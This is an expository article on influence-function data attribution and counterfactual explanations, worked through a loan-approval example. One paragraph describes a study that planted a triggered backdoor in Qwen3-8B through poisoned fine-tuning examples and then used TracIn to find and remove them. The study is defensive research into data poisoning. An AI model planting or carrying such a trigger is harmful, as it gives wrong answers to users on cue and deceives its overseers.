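Suppose a simple model predicts the same number of late payments for everyone, and three past borrowers had 1, 2 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the third borrower is 3 − 6 = −3. Dividing by the number of borrowers gives an estimated shift of −3/3 = −1 from removing that borrower, so the new prediction is 2. The correct value is 1.5, the average of the remaining two. The estimate is poor because one borrower in three is a large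 part of the data, but with 1,000 borrowers it would be within 0.1% of the true shift.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a network with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of neural networks.

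Researchers therefore use approximations. Gradient similarity replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and compares the two gradients. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC builds the curvature of each layer out of smaller matrices. *Trajectory-based* methods, such as TracIn, instead follow the training process through saved checkpoints, so they work even if the model hasn't reached a minimum. All of these methods need the model's gradients, so they are model-specific.

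### Tests of influence scores

In 2021, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates for deep networks were fragile, because the networks violated the method's assumptions and the estimates didn't match the results of leave-one-out retraining. Juhan Bae and colleagues replied the following year that the estimates more closely match the effect of removing an example while penalising changes to the model's original predictions. If so, earlier tests had compared the estimates with the wrong quantity. But a lender still can't use them to find out what a model would have predicted if it had been trained without a certain loan.

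Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score depends on what behaviour is measured, how the data changes, and how the model is assumed to respond. Two accurate methods can therefore disagree if they make different choices about these. The team tested this with a logistic regression trained on images of clothing. The model was simple enough to calculate influence accurately, but different choices still gave different rankings. The ranking for a single training update was almost uncorrelated with the ranking for a small change followed by full re-optimisation.

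The choice of behaviour also made a large difference in a practical test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions, including poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. TracIn scored 0.872 out of 1 at finding those examples when it measured the model's raw score for the target answer, but 0.481 when it measured the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking reduced the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. No single choice was best for every method. On photos with wrong labels, switching from loss to the raw score improved TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of an inverse-Hessian method from 0.535 to 0.421.

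Some errors come from poor approximations. Trajectory-based methods usually assume training with plain gradient descent, but most modern models use an optimizer called AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected for this and compared the scores with the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 at the lowest learning rate they tried. Higher learning rates made the scores less accurate. Even with the correction, a small network trained on handwritten digits reached a correlation of only 0.205 at its highest rate.

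In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the top-ranked examples are relevant to what a language model has learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they removed the sentences containing it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first model had evidently learned these from the removed sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten top-ranked examples were among the removed sentences. They did the same for facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of.

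The influence methods did best on sentences like "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. Their best result was 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, their best result was 35% with one training corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the right sentences for reflexives every time, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the other patterns. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

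Many of the other top-ranked sentences were relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee, for instance, can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. The results were weaker for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Influence functions did better here than the fragility findings might suggest, but someone using them to find the source of a fact would mostly see sentences that don't state it. These results also come from small models, each trained with only one random seed.

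Part of the difficulty may come from asking about a single sentence, since training examples can score highly just by sharing its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. Filtering by concept influence was more effective than filtering by ordinary influence functions at changing how evil the retrained model was. A rougher version, which only compares each example's activations with the concept direction, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161 seconds.

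### Choosing a few examples to show

The top five examples in an accurate ranking may be near-duplicates, so a developer needs more than the ranking to choose which five to show. The usual practice of adding up individual influences ignores this overlap. If a lender adds two almost identical loans to its training data, the second changes the model less than the first, but the sum counts both in full.

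Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair. Let $d_i$ be the estimated shift in the parameters from removing example $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of a target $f$, such as the loss on test data. Their estimate of how removing a group $S$ changes $f$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} g^{\top} d_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} d_i^{\top} H_f\, d_j$$

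Here $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. The first part is the usual sum, and the second part usually grows when examples push the model in similar directions. On six combinations of dataset and model, this estimate always matched retraining results better than the usual sum did, with rank correlations up to 0.67 higher. The researchers also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. These models averaged 66.9 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the usual influence scores. This shows that redundancy matters for training, though a good training set isn't necessarily a good explanation.

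In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compare ways to select examples for an explanation. They measure how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients reconstructs the gradient of the case being explained. Guessing a gradient of zero would score 0 decibels, and higher scores are better. For sets of ten, the most influential examples scored about −22 decibels with either of two influence methods, while random examples scored −2.6. Choosing examples that also covered more of the top 100 raised the score by a few decibels, but it was still lower than for random examples. The ten examples with the most word overlap scored +22, and a selection that balanced overlap with coverage reached +30.

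The *least* influential examples scored −0.1, better than random. This probably reflects the measure more than the examples. The weights must add up to 1, so examples with large, irrelevant gradients do badly, while examples with tiny gradients come close to the zero guess. Scores above 0 are more informative, and they correlated at 0.58 with how much training on the selected examples made the model's original answer more likely.

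Schoenegger and Roth did not test their selections on people, and Poché and colleagues say that more user studies are needed to establish whether influential examples help. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople, who chose and sorted cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including similar and typical examples. They aimed to help designers choose among the forms, so they didn't test whether examples alone help people predict what a model will do.

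## How counterfactual explanations are found

Most counterfactual methods start from the rejected applicant's own figures and change them just enough to alter the decision. The applicant, with an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 15, is 40 points short. Another 13.3 in savings or 20 in income would close the gap. Paying off the debt would add only 15 points, so the lender would still reject the application. Combined changes can also work, such as 5 more in savings and 12.5 more in income.

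In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. They took the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophers such as David Lewis. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring the company to reveal how its model works.

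### Searching for the smallest change

During training, a program holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the counterfactual, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the wanted output. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the original. The program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance, they suggest

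$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median distance of past cases from that feature's median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot between people.

Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 5 for both savings and debt. Changing income by one MAD then shifts the score by 20 points, compared with 15 for savings and 5 for debt, so the program changes only income. If it raises income by $t$, the loss is $\lambda(40 - 2t)^2 + t/10$, which is smallest at $t = 20 - 1/(80\lambda)$.

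| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47.5 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 58.75 | 117.5 |
| 0.1 | 59.88 | 119.75 |
| 1 | 59.99 | 119.98 |

The score never quite reaches 120, because the distance term keeps the answer slightly closer to the original input. A developer can avoid this by setting the target slightly above the threshold. There is no such formula for a neural network, so an optimizer uses the gradient to change the input in small steps. This search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

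### How the distance decides the answer

The income of 60 is "closest" only under that particular distance. Other reasonable choices give other answers for the same applicant and model.

| Distance | Closest approved application (income, savings, debt) |
|---|---|
| Sum of changes, each divided by its MAD | (60, 5, 15) |
| The same, if savings had a MAD of 10 | (40, 18.3, 15) |
| Plain sum of changes | (40, 18.3, 15) |
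| Plain sum of squared changes | (45.7, 13.6, 12.1) |

Squaring makes one large change more expensive than several small ones, so the last answer alters everything.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT entrance exam. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, the plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4. The MAD-weighted distance kept the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9. The first searches also gave this student a race of −1, although the data used only 0 and 1, so the researchers restricted race to those two values.

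Scaling features by their median absolute deviation (MAD) makes them comparable but doesn't measure how hard they are to change. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two competing lenders. In one lender's data, a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in the other's it is equivalent to $10,000. The lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard that person would find either change.

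### Actionability, plausibility and sparsity

A counterfactual is *actionable* if the person can carry it out. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that lets users limit the search by setting a range for each feature or listing the features that may change. These limits can leave no solution. For example, if our applicant can't save more or earn above 50, even clearing the debt brings the score to only 115.

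*Plausibility* means that the changed case resembles real ones. If approved applicants usually have savings of about a fifth of their income, (60, 5, 15) is unusual. (51.9, 10.4, 15) fits the pattern better but is slightly further from the original case, at 2.27 MADs instead of 2. Some methods train a second model to estimate how common each combination of features is, and penalise rare ones. Others search only among cases that a generative model can produce, or pull the counterfactual towards a typical approved case. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead proposes changing how the original model is trained, so that its counterfactuals are more plausible and actionable.

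*Sparsity* means changing few features. The MAD-weighted sum encourages this, and DiCE adds a clean-up step that restores slightly changed features to their original values as long as the decision holds. Suppose the search returns (62, 7, 14), which scores 131. Restoring the debt gives 130, and restoring the savings gives 124. The decision holds at both scores, so only the change in income remains.

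### Diversity

One counterfactual may be useless to someone who can't change that feature. DiCE therefore searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i), y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

The first two terms correspond to those of Wachter and colleagues, but yloss is zero once the model favours the wanted outcome by a set margin, so moving an applicant further past the threshold doesn't reduce it. The new term, diversity, is the determinant of a matrix with entries $K_{ij} = 1/(1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j))$. For two counterfactuals at distance $D$, it equals $1 - 1/(1+D)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE measures distance as the average MAD-weighted difference across features. Two counterfactuals that change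 only income, to 60 and 61, therefore have a diversity of only 0.06, while the income-only and savings-only counterfactuals have a diversity of 0.85.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. On the bail data, most of the next best method's ten were duplicates or failed to change the prediction. DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the alternatives, but lay further from the original input. Some suggestions were useless as advice, such as getting married to earn more, which probably reflects a correlation in the census data.

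### Robustness when the model changes

Saving 13.3 thousand dollars takes time, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. If the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9, an applicant who has raised their income to 60 scores 114 and is rejected again. With an income of 64, the applicant would still have been approved.

Researchers build in such a margin in several ways. RobX tests many points around a candidate and, if the model's output there is too low or too variable, moves the candidate towards a safer training case. BetaRCE trains a collection of alternative models and looks for a candidate that would probably remain valid under most of them. RNCE checks that a candidate remains valid under every change to the network's weights up to a fixed size. AP∆S samples such changes at random and gives a probabilistic guarantee. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual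 Explanations* (2026) points out that RobX needs careful tuning for each dataset and assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, while BetaRCE must query all of its models for every candidate.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested these methods against the same eight kinds of model change, including new training data, different random starting weights and different network sizes. The table gives averages over the eight for HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. Distance is the average change per feature, in MADs.

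| Method | Counterfactuals still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest real case | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| AP∆S | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Most of the robust methods require about twice as large a change from the applicant as Wachter's method does. AP∆S is an exception, since it beats Wachter's method on both measures, but on breast-cancer data only 11% of its counterfactuals remained valid after retraining from new starting weights. They remained valid 94% of the time under small weight changes, the kind its guarantee covers. Such changes altered under 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered almost 5%. A guarantee against small weight changes therefore gives little assurance that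 a counterfactual will remain valid after ordinary retraining.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues also suggested a legal solution in which the lender treats the counterfactual as a promise and approves anyone who makes the recommended change, even if the model is different by then. This would protect the applicant without demanding a larger change, but the lender would bear the risk that the old advice was wrong.

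People may also not make exactly the change a counterfactual suggests. If a model favours two to four years in a job over five or more, someone who waits too long could be rejected. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that returns a region of acceptable changes instead of a single point.

### Measured trade-offs

No method does best on every requirement. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz et al., 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. Wachter's method and CADEX produced counterfactuals that stayed close to the original but could be unrealistic. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features, but its counterfactuals were only moderately plausible. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which model the data's distribution, produced plausible counterfactuals that almost always worked. Methods that seek one change for a whole population had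 a harder task, and one of them, AReS, succeeded only 17% of the time on census data.

*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. On one standard dataset, its method changed the prediction every time, while a rival, Glacier, did so 36% of the time. Its method also scored better on plausibility, but its changes were more than twice as large in total as Glacier's. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) found that plausibility can also reduce diversity, because strongly related features can't vary freely without producing odd combinations.

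These measurements may not capture what people want. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Of seven standard metrics, only the one measuring how much closer a counterfactual lies to its new class than to any other correlated significantly with overall ratings across the three datasets, at 0.31. The correlations for sparsity and distance were below 0.1 in size, and some metrics' correlations changed sign between datasets. The study used only one method to generate the counterfactuals and was too small to detect weak relationships reliably within each dataset, but a metric that closely matched human judgment should still have shown a strong correlation.

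### Nine axioms and five types

All the methods above look for a change that would alter one decision. Amgoud and Cooper's *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (February 2026) examines what other kinds of counterfactual are possible. It treats an explanation as a set of feature values and defines nine axioms that a method might satisfy.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
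| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values the case has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by every case with that decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing all the listed values changes the decision, whatever replaces them |
| Novelty | It contains only values the case lacks |
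| Strong Validity | Every case with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting the listed values into this case changes its decision |

Seven combinations of properties have been proved impossible for any method that has to work on every classifier. For example, a non-empty explanation can't satisfy both Feasibility and Novelty, because its values can't be both present and absent. Another impossible combination is Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, which can't all hold for an example classifier that chooses where to take a friend.

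| | Likes climbing | Likes reading | Likes skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier picks the cinema. Replacing "freezing" doesn't guarantee a different choice, because a reader also goes to the cinema in mild weather. Replacing "reading" doesn't either, because a climber goes to the cinema when it's freezing. Even replacing both can fail, because a skier goes to the cinema in mild weather. Since no set of current values guarantees a different choice when replaced, a method that requires both Feasibility and Sceptical Validity returns nothing.

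The axioms yield five types of counterfactual. *Necessary reasons* are present values whose removal would change the decision, and *sufficient reasons* are values whose presence would change it. Global types apply to a whole class. Among the local types, "sceptical" ones guarantee a change more broadly than "credulous" ones.

| Type | What it contains | For the freezing day and the reader |
|---|---|---|
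| Global necessary | Values that every case in the class has | None (for the beach: hot) |
| Sceptical necessary | Present values whose replacement always changes this decision | None (for a climber on a mild day: mild, or climbing) |
| Global sufficient | Values that rule out the class wherever they occur | Hot; freezing and skiing together |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, but only values new to this case | Hot; mild and climbing together |
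| Credulous sufficient | New values that change this decision if the rest stays the same | Hot; skiing |

As the last two rows show, "skiing" is a credulous reason because a freezing day with a skier leads to the mountain, but it isn't a sceptical one because a mild day with a skier still leads to the cinema.

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, produce credulous sufficient reasons. For example, "an income of 60" works for our applicant, but someone with that income, no savings and a debt of 20 scores only 100. If nobody could owe more than 50, an income of 85 would be a sceptical reason, because it would guarantee approval whatever the other figures were. Credulous reasons always exist, and a program can check a proposed one by running the classifier once. Checking a sceptical reason can require showing that no combination of the remaining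 features changes the outcome.

They suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are short. They base this on psychological research and didn't test it on users. For models with numerical features, necessary reasons may not exist, which is a serious problem. Our applicant has no sceptical necessary reason, since changing any or all of the three figures by a dollar still leads to rejection.

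### Who chooses the counterfactual?

The loan model has infinitely many counterfactuals, because any mixture of changes worth 40 points is enough. Barocas and colleagues object that whoever picks one gains power over the applicant. A lender could describe the changes that lead to the loan earning it the most interest, without mentioning that a different change would qualify the applicant for a cheaper loan. Even a well-meaning lender doesn't know whether the applicant could more easily find a better job or cut their spending. It could collect data on their health, family and plans to find out, but that would invade the privacy of the person whose autonomy the explanation is meant to protect.

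One option is to show applicants several diverse counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, and let them choose. Someone still has to decide which few to show, and in DiCE that depends partly on the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Applicants could also state their own limits or explore changes with an interactive tool. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) likewise suggests that people could make the trade-offs between criteria themselves.

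Barocas and colleagues consider such approaches promising but warn that they may reveal the model. Three exact counterfactuals are enough to reveal the loan formula: an income of 60, savings of 18.3, or an income of 52.5 with no debt. Anyone who knows that the rule is linear can use these to work out the cut-off and how much each factor counts. Savings count one and a half times as much as income, and debt counts half as much as income but against the applicant. Copying a neural network would take many more counterfactuals, but a company that wants to keep its model secret still has a reason to limit how many it gives out.

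Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. They also propose exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Disclosure would let an outsider spot a skewed distance measure, but only the legal duty would require the lender to mention a cheaper loan.

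## How counterfactuals differ from feature attributions

For the rejected applicant, the Shapley values rank income (−20) above savings (−15) and debt (−5). But the smallest single change that would lead to approval is a $13,300 increase in savings. Income would have to rise by $20,000, and paying off the debt alone wouldn't be enough.

Both calculations are correct. For a linear model $f$ with weights $w_i$ and a threshold $t$, they are

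$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i), \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{t - f(x)}{w_i}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ relative to a reference value $r_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the change in that feature that would close the gap by itself. Income has the larger Shapley value because it is further below its average. That distance doesn't appear in the second formula, where savings need the smaller change because each thousand adds 3 points instead of 2.

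The threshold doesn't appear in the first formula. If the lender lowered it to 100, the applicant would need only half as much extra income or savings, and at 95, paying off the debt would be enough. The Shapley values would stay at −20, −15 and −5 in both cases. If other applicants became richer, the Shapley values would change but the counterfactuals wouldn't.

The average applicant, who scores exactly 120, is also a counterfactual, but it changes all three figures. An attribution method takes a comparison case like this as given and divides up the difference in score, while a counterfactual method has to find the case.

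### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) compares the two types of explanation using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of a particular event. Here the event is the model's output, and the possible causes are the feature values.

Their example can be recast as a points system. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 1 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 5. An applicant with all three has 6. The job is a *but-for cause* of the approval, because the lender would reject the applicant without it if nothing else changed. The savings are not, since the applicant would still have 5 points without them. But they are an *actual cause*, a weaker notion that allows other features to be changed first. If the applicant had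 no guarantor, they would need the savings to be approved. A set of features is *sufficient* if it guarantees approval whatever the other features are. No single feature is sufficient here, but the job and the savings together are.

Few features of a realistic model are strictly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues measure degrees of each. With only but-for causes allowed, the measures are

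$$\alpha = \Pr\bigl(f(a', x_{-j}) \neq y^*\bigr), \qquad \beta = \Pr\bigl(f(a, x'_{-j}) = y^*\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the applicant's value for feature $j$, $x_{-j}$ stands for the other features, and $y^*$ is the original output. Necessity, $\alpha$, is how often the output changes when only feature $j$ takes new values $a'$. Sufficiency, $\beta$, is how often the output stays the same when feature $j$ keeps its value and the others vary.

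Both depend on which alternative values are considered. For the original loan model, suppose incomes from 0 to 100 are equally likely, as are savings and debts from 0 to 50.

| | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity for the rejection | 40% | 63% | 0% |
| Sufficiency for the rejection | 43% | 65% | 30% |
| Shapley value of the score | −20 | −60 | +10 |

The lender would reject 35% of these imaginary applicants. Keeping savings at 5 raises that to 65%, while keeping debt at 15 lowers it to 30%. The Shapley values follow the same pattern, but they differ from the earlier ones because the average applicant now has savings of 25 and debt of 25.

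Mothilal and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals reflect whether a feature value is necessary for a prediction, while LIME and SHAP reflect whether it is sufficient. A counterfactual method changes a few features and leaves the rest alone, whereas LIME and SHAP estimate what a feature value contributes while the others vary. The two approaches can disagree sharply about how much a feature matters. For example, a model might approve applicants when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$, with both features between 0 and 1. If an applicant has 1 for both and all values are equally likely, keeping $x_2$ at 1 while $x_1$ varies preserves the approval only 11% of the time, but changing $x_2$ alone reverses it half the time. An attribution would make $x_2$ look minor, yet a counterfactual might consist of lowering it to 0.49.

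The claim is only roughly true of Shapley values. In the orders where a feature is switched last, all the others already have the applicant's values, so the calculation is a but-for test against the reference value. In the orders where it is switched first, the calculation is closer to a test of sufficiency. With three features, each case gets a third of the weight, so a Shapley value combines both tests.

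Whether counterfactuals show necessity depends on the definition used. Amgoud and Cooper class most counterfactuals as sufficient reasons because they describe a change by its effect on the new decision, whereas Mothilal and colleagues describe the same change by its effect on the old decision.

Under the strict definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the prediction. The applicant's income and savings form such a set, because nobody with those figures can score above 95. Debt is therefore irrelevant to the rejection, even though its Shapley value relative to the original average applicant is −5. That value correctly gives debt's contribution to the score but could mislead someone who wants to understand the decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses purpose-built regression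 models to argue more broadly that SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter.

Researchers can also look for both properties at once. For models that classify time series, *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) defines the probability that keeping the highlighted parts of a series preserves the prediction and removing them changes it.

### Testing the top-ranked features

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a model's prediction. They used 200 inputs from each of the Adult-Income, LendingClub and German-Credit datasets. To measure necessity, they used DiCE and Wachter's method to search for counterfactuals that changed only the first-, second- or third-ranked feature, and recorded how often the search succeeded. To measure sufficiency, they froze that feature, let the others change, and recorded how far the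 success rate fell.

On German-Credit, the top three features each had a necessity below 50%, and often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced a counterfactual almost every time. Higher-ranked features still tended to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings weren't arbitrary. Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit because the search could nearly always find a counterfactual with the feature held fixed.

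LendingClub's data has one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company assigns from credit scores and other factors. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature alone was almost always enough to generate one counterfactual, but the success rate fell quickly when the researchers asked for more.

The test's design partly explains these results. German-Credit has 20 features, so the comparison is between one feature and 17 that can change together. The researchers also counted distinct counterfactuals, and changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one. Even so, the low percentages show that a person can't assume changing a top-ranked feature would change the decision. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) has since applied the same kind of test to LIME and SHAP in prospect risking,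 estimating the chance that a drilling site holds oil or gas.

Counterfactuals can also rank features by how often each one changes across a set of counterfactuals. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's ranking scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and sometimes negative. For 98% of inputs, the two features DiCE changed most were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant had to support. LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. But Wachter's method, which also generates counterfactuals, agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE, so the difference between counterfactuals and feature attributions explains only part of the disagreement.

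### When the two kinds of score coincide

In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain how a SHAP score differs from a count of changed features. SHAP normally explains the model's numerical output, while counterfactuals explain its decision. Shapley values must also add up to a fixed total, which isn't required of counts. Finally, SHAP shows how much each feature matters, whereas a single counterfactual only shows which features changed.

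They removed the first two differences by computing Shapley values for the decision, with the counterfactual as the reference, and by giving each of the $c$ changed features a count of $1/c$. The two kinds of score are then equal if every change in the counterfactual is needed, meaning that undoing any one or more of them restores the original decision.

For our applicant, raising income to 52.5 and savings to 10 is a counterfactual of this kind. Neither change is enough alone, so both methods split the credit equally. Suppose a search instead returns an income of 60 and a debt of 10. The lender would approve the applicant without the change in debt, so the Shapley calculation gives all the credit to income, but the count still gives half to debt.

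With more complicated rules, the Shapley values also show how much each feature matters. In one of the paper's examples, the model requires $x_1$ together with either $x_2$ or both $x_3$ and $x_4$. The counterfactual switches off all four features and a fifth that the model never uses. The Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, while the count gives each feature 1/5.

Albini and colleagues measured how superfluous changes, meaning those the decision doesn't depend on, affect feature rankings in models of home-equity credit, consumer loans and income. Removing these changes from the counterfactuals altered the count-based rankings more than the SHAP-based ones. The rank correlation between the old and new count-based scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.77. Their counterfactuals were real neighbouring cases, which usually differ from the applicant in many features, so methods that aim for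 sparsity should be affected less. Still, anyone who ranks features by counting should remove superfluous changes first.

### Responsiveness scores

A necessary feature, as Mothilal and colleagues define it, may be one that nobody can change, such as age. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, therefore count only changes that a person could make:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

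$A_j(x)$ is the set of possible actions on feature $j$, including any changes they cause in other features. For example, lengthening an account's history by two years also makes its owner two years older. The score is the share of those actions that lead to approval.

In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been rejected. These are the applicant's options for changing one feature.

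| Action | Loans | Guarantor | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay off one loan | 2 | no | 24 | approved |
| pay off two loans | 1 | no | 24 | rejected |
| pay off all three | 0 | no | 24 | approved |
| find a guarantor | 3 | yes | 24 | approved |

The number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3, the guarantor has 1, and age has 0 because the applicant can't change it.

Some people have no way to get approved. In another constructed example, the most accurate model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A 65-year-old who saved more would still be rejected, but any list of important features would wrongly suggest that they could change the decision.

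Cheon and colleagues checked how often this happens on three credit datasets. For each person a model rejected, they took the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, because American lenders commonly fill rejection letters this way. With logistic regression on HELOC, the home-equity dataset, 92.7% of LIME's explanations and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no feature that could change the outcome on its own. But 22.2% of the rejected people had no recourse at all, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together. No explanation could have included such a feature for these people, so a fairer comparison starts with those who could have changed the outcome with a single feature.

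| Dataset (logistic regression) | Rejected people with a single-feature option | LIME named one | SHAP named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |

All percentages are shares of the people rejected. SHAP thus found an option for just over half of the HELOC applicants who had one, and for none of those in German Credit. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised its HELOC figure only to 29.7%, so unchangeable features were not the main problem. These are best-case figures because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, and not changes that many people can't make, such as doubling their income.

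A list of responsive features can still lack essential details. One applicant in the Give Me Credit data was using 99% of their available credit. An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approved by changing their income, but only by earning at least $581 less. A counterfactual would include the direction and amount of the change. But a single counterfactual of 66% would not show that the first applicant would be rejected at 55%.

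### Recourse and robustness

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, meaning that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. This is different from a counterfactual remaining valid after the lender retrains its model. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, explanations cannot both be robust across similar applicants and provide recourse.

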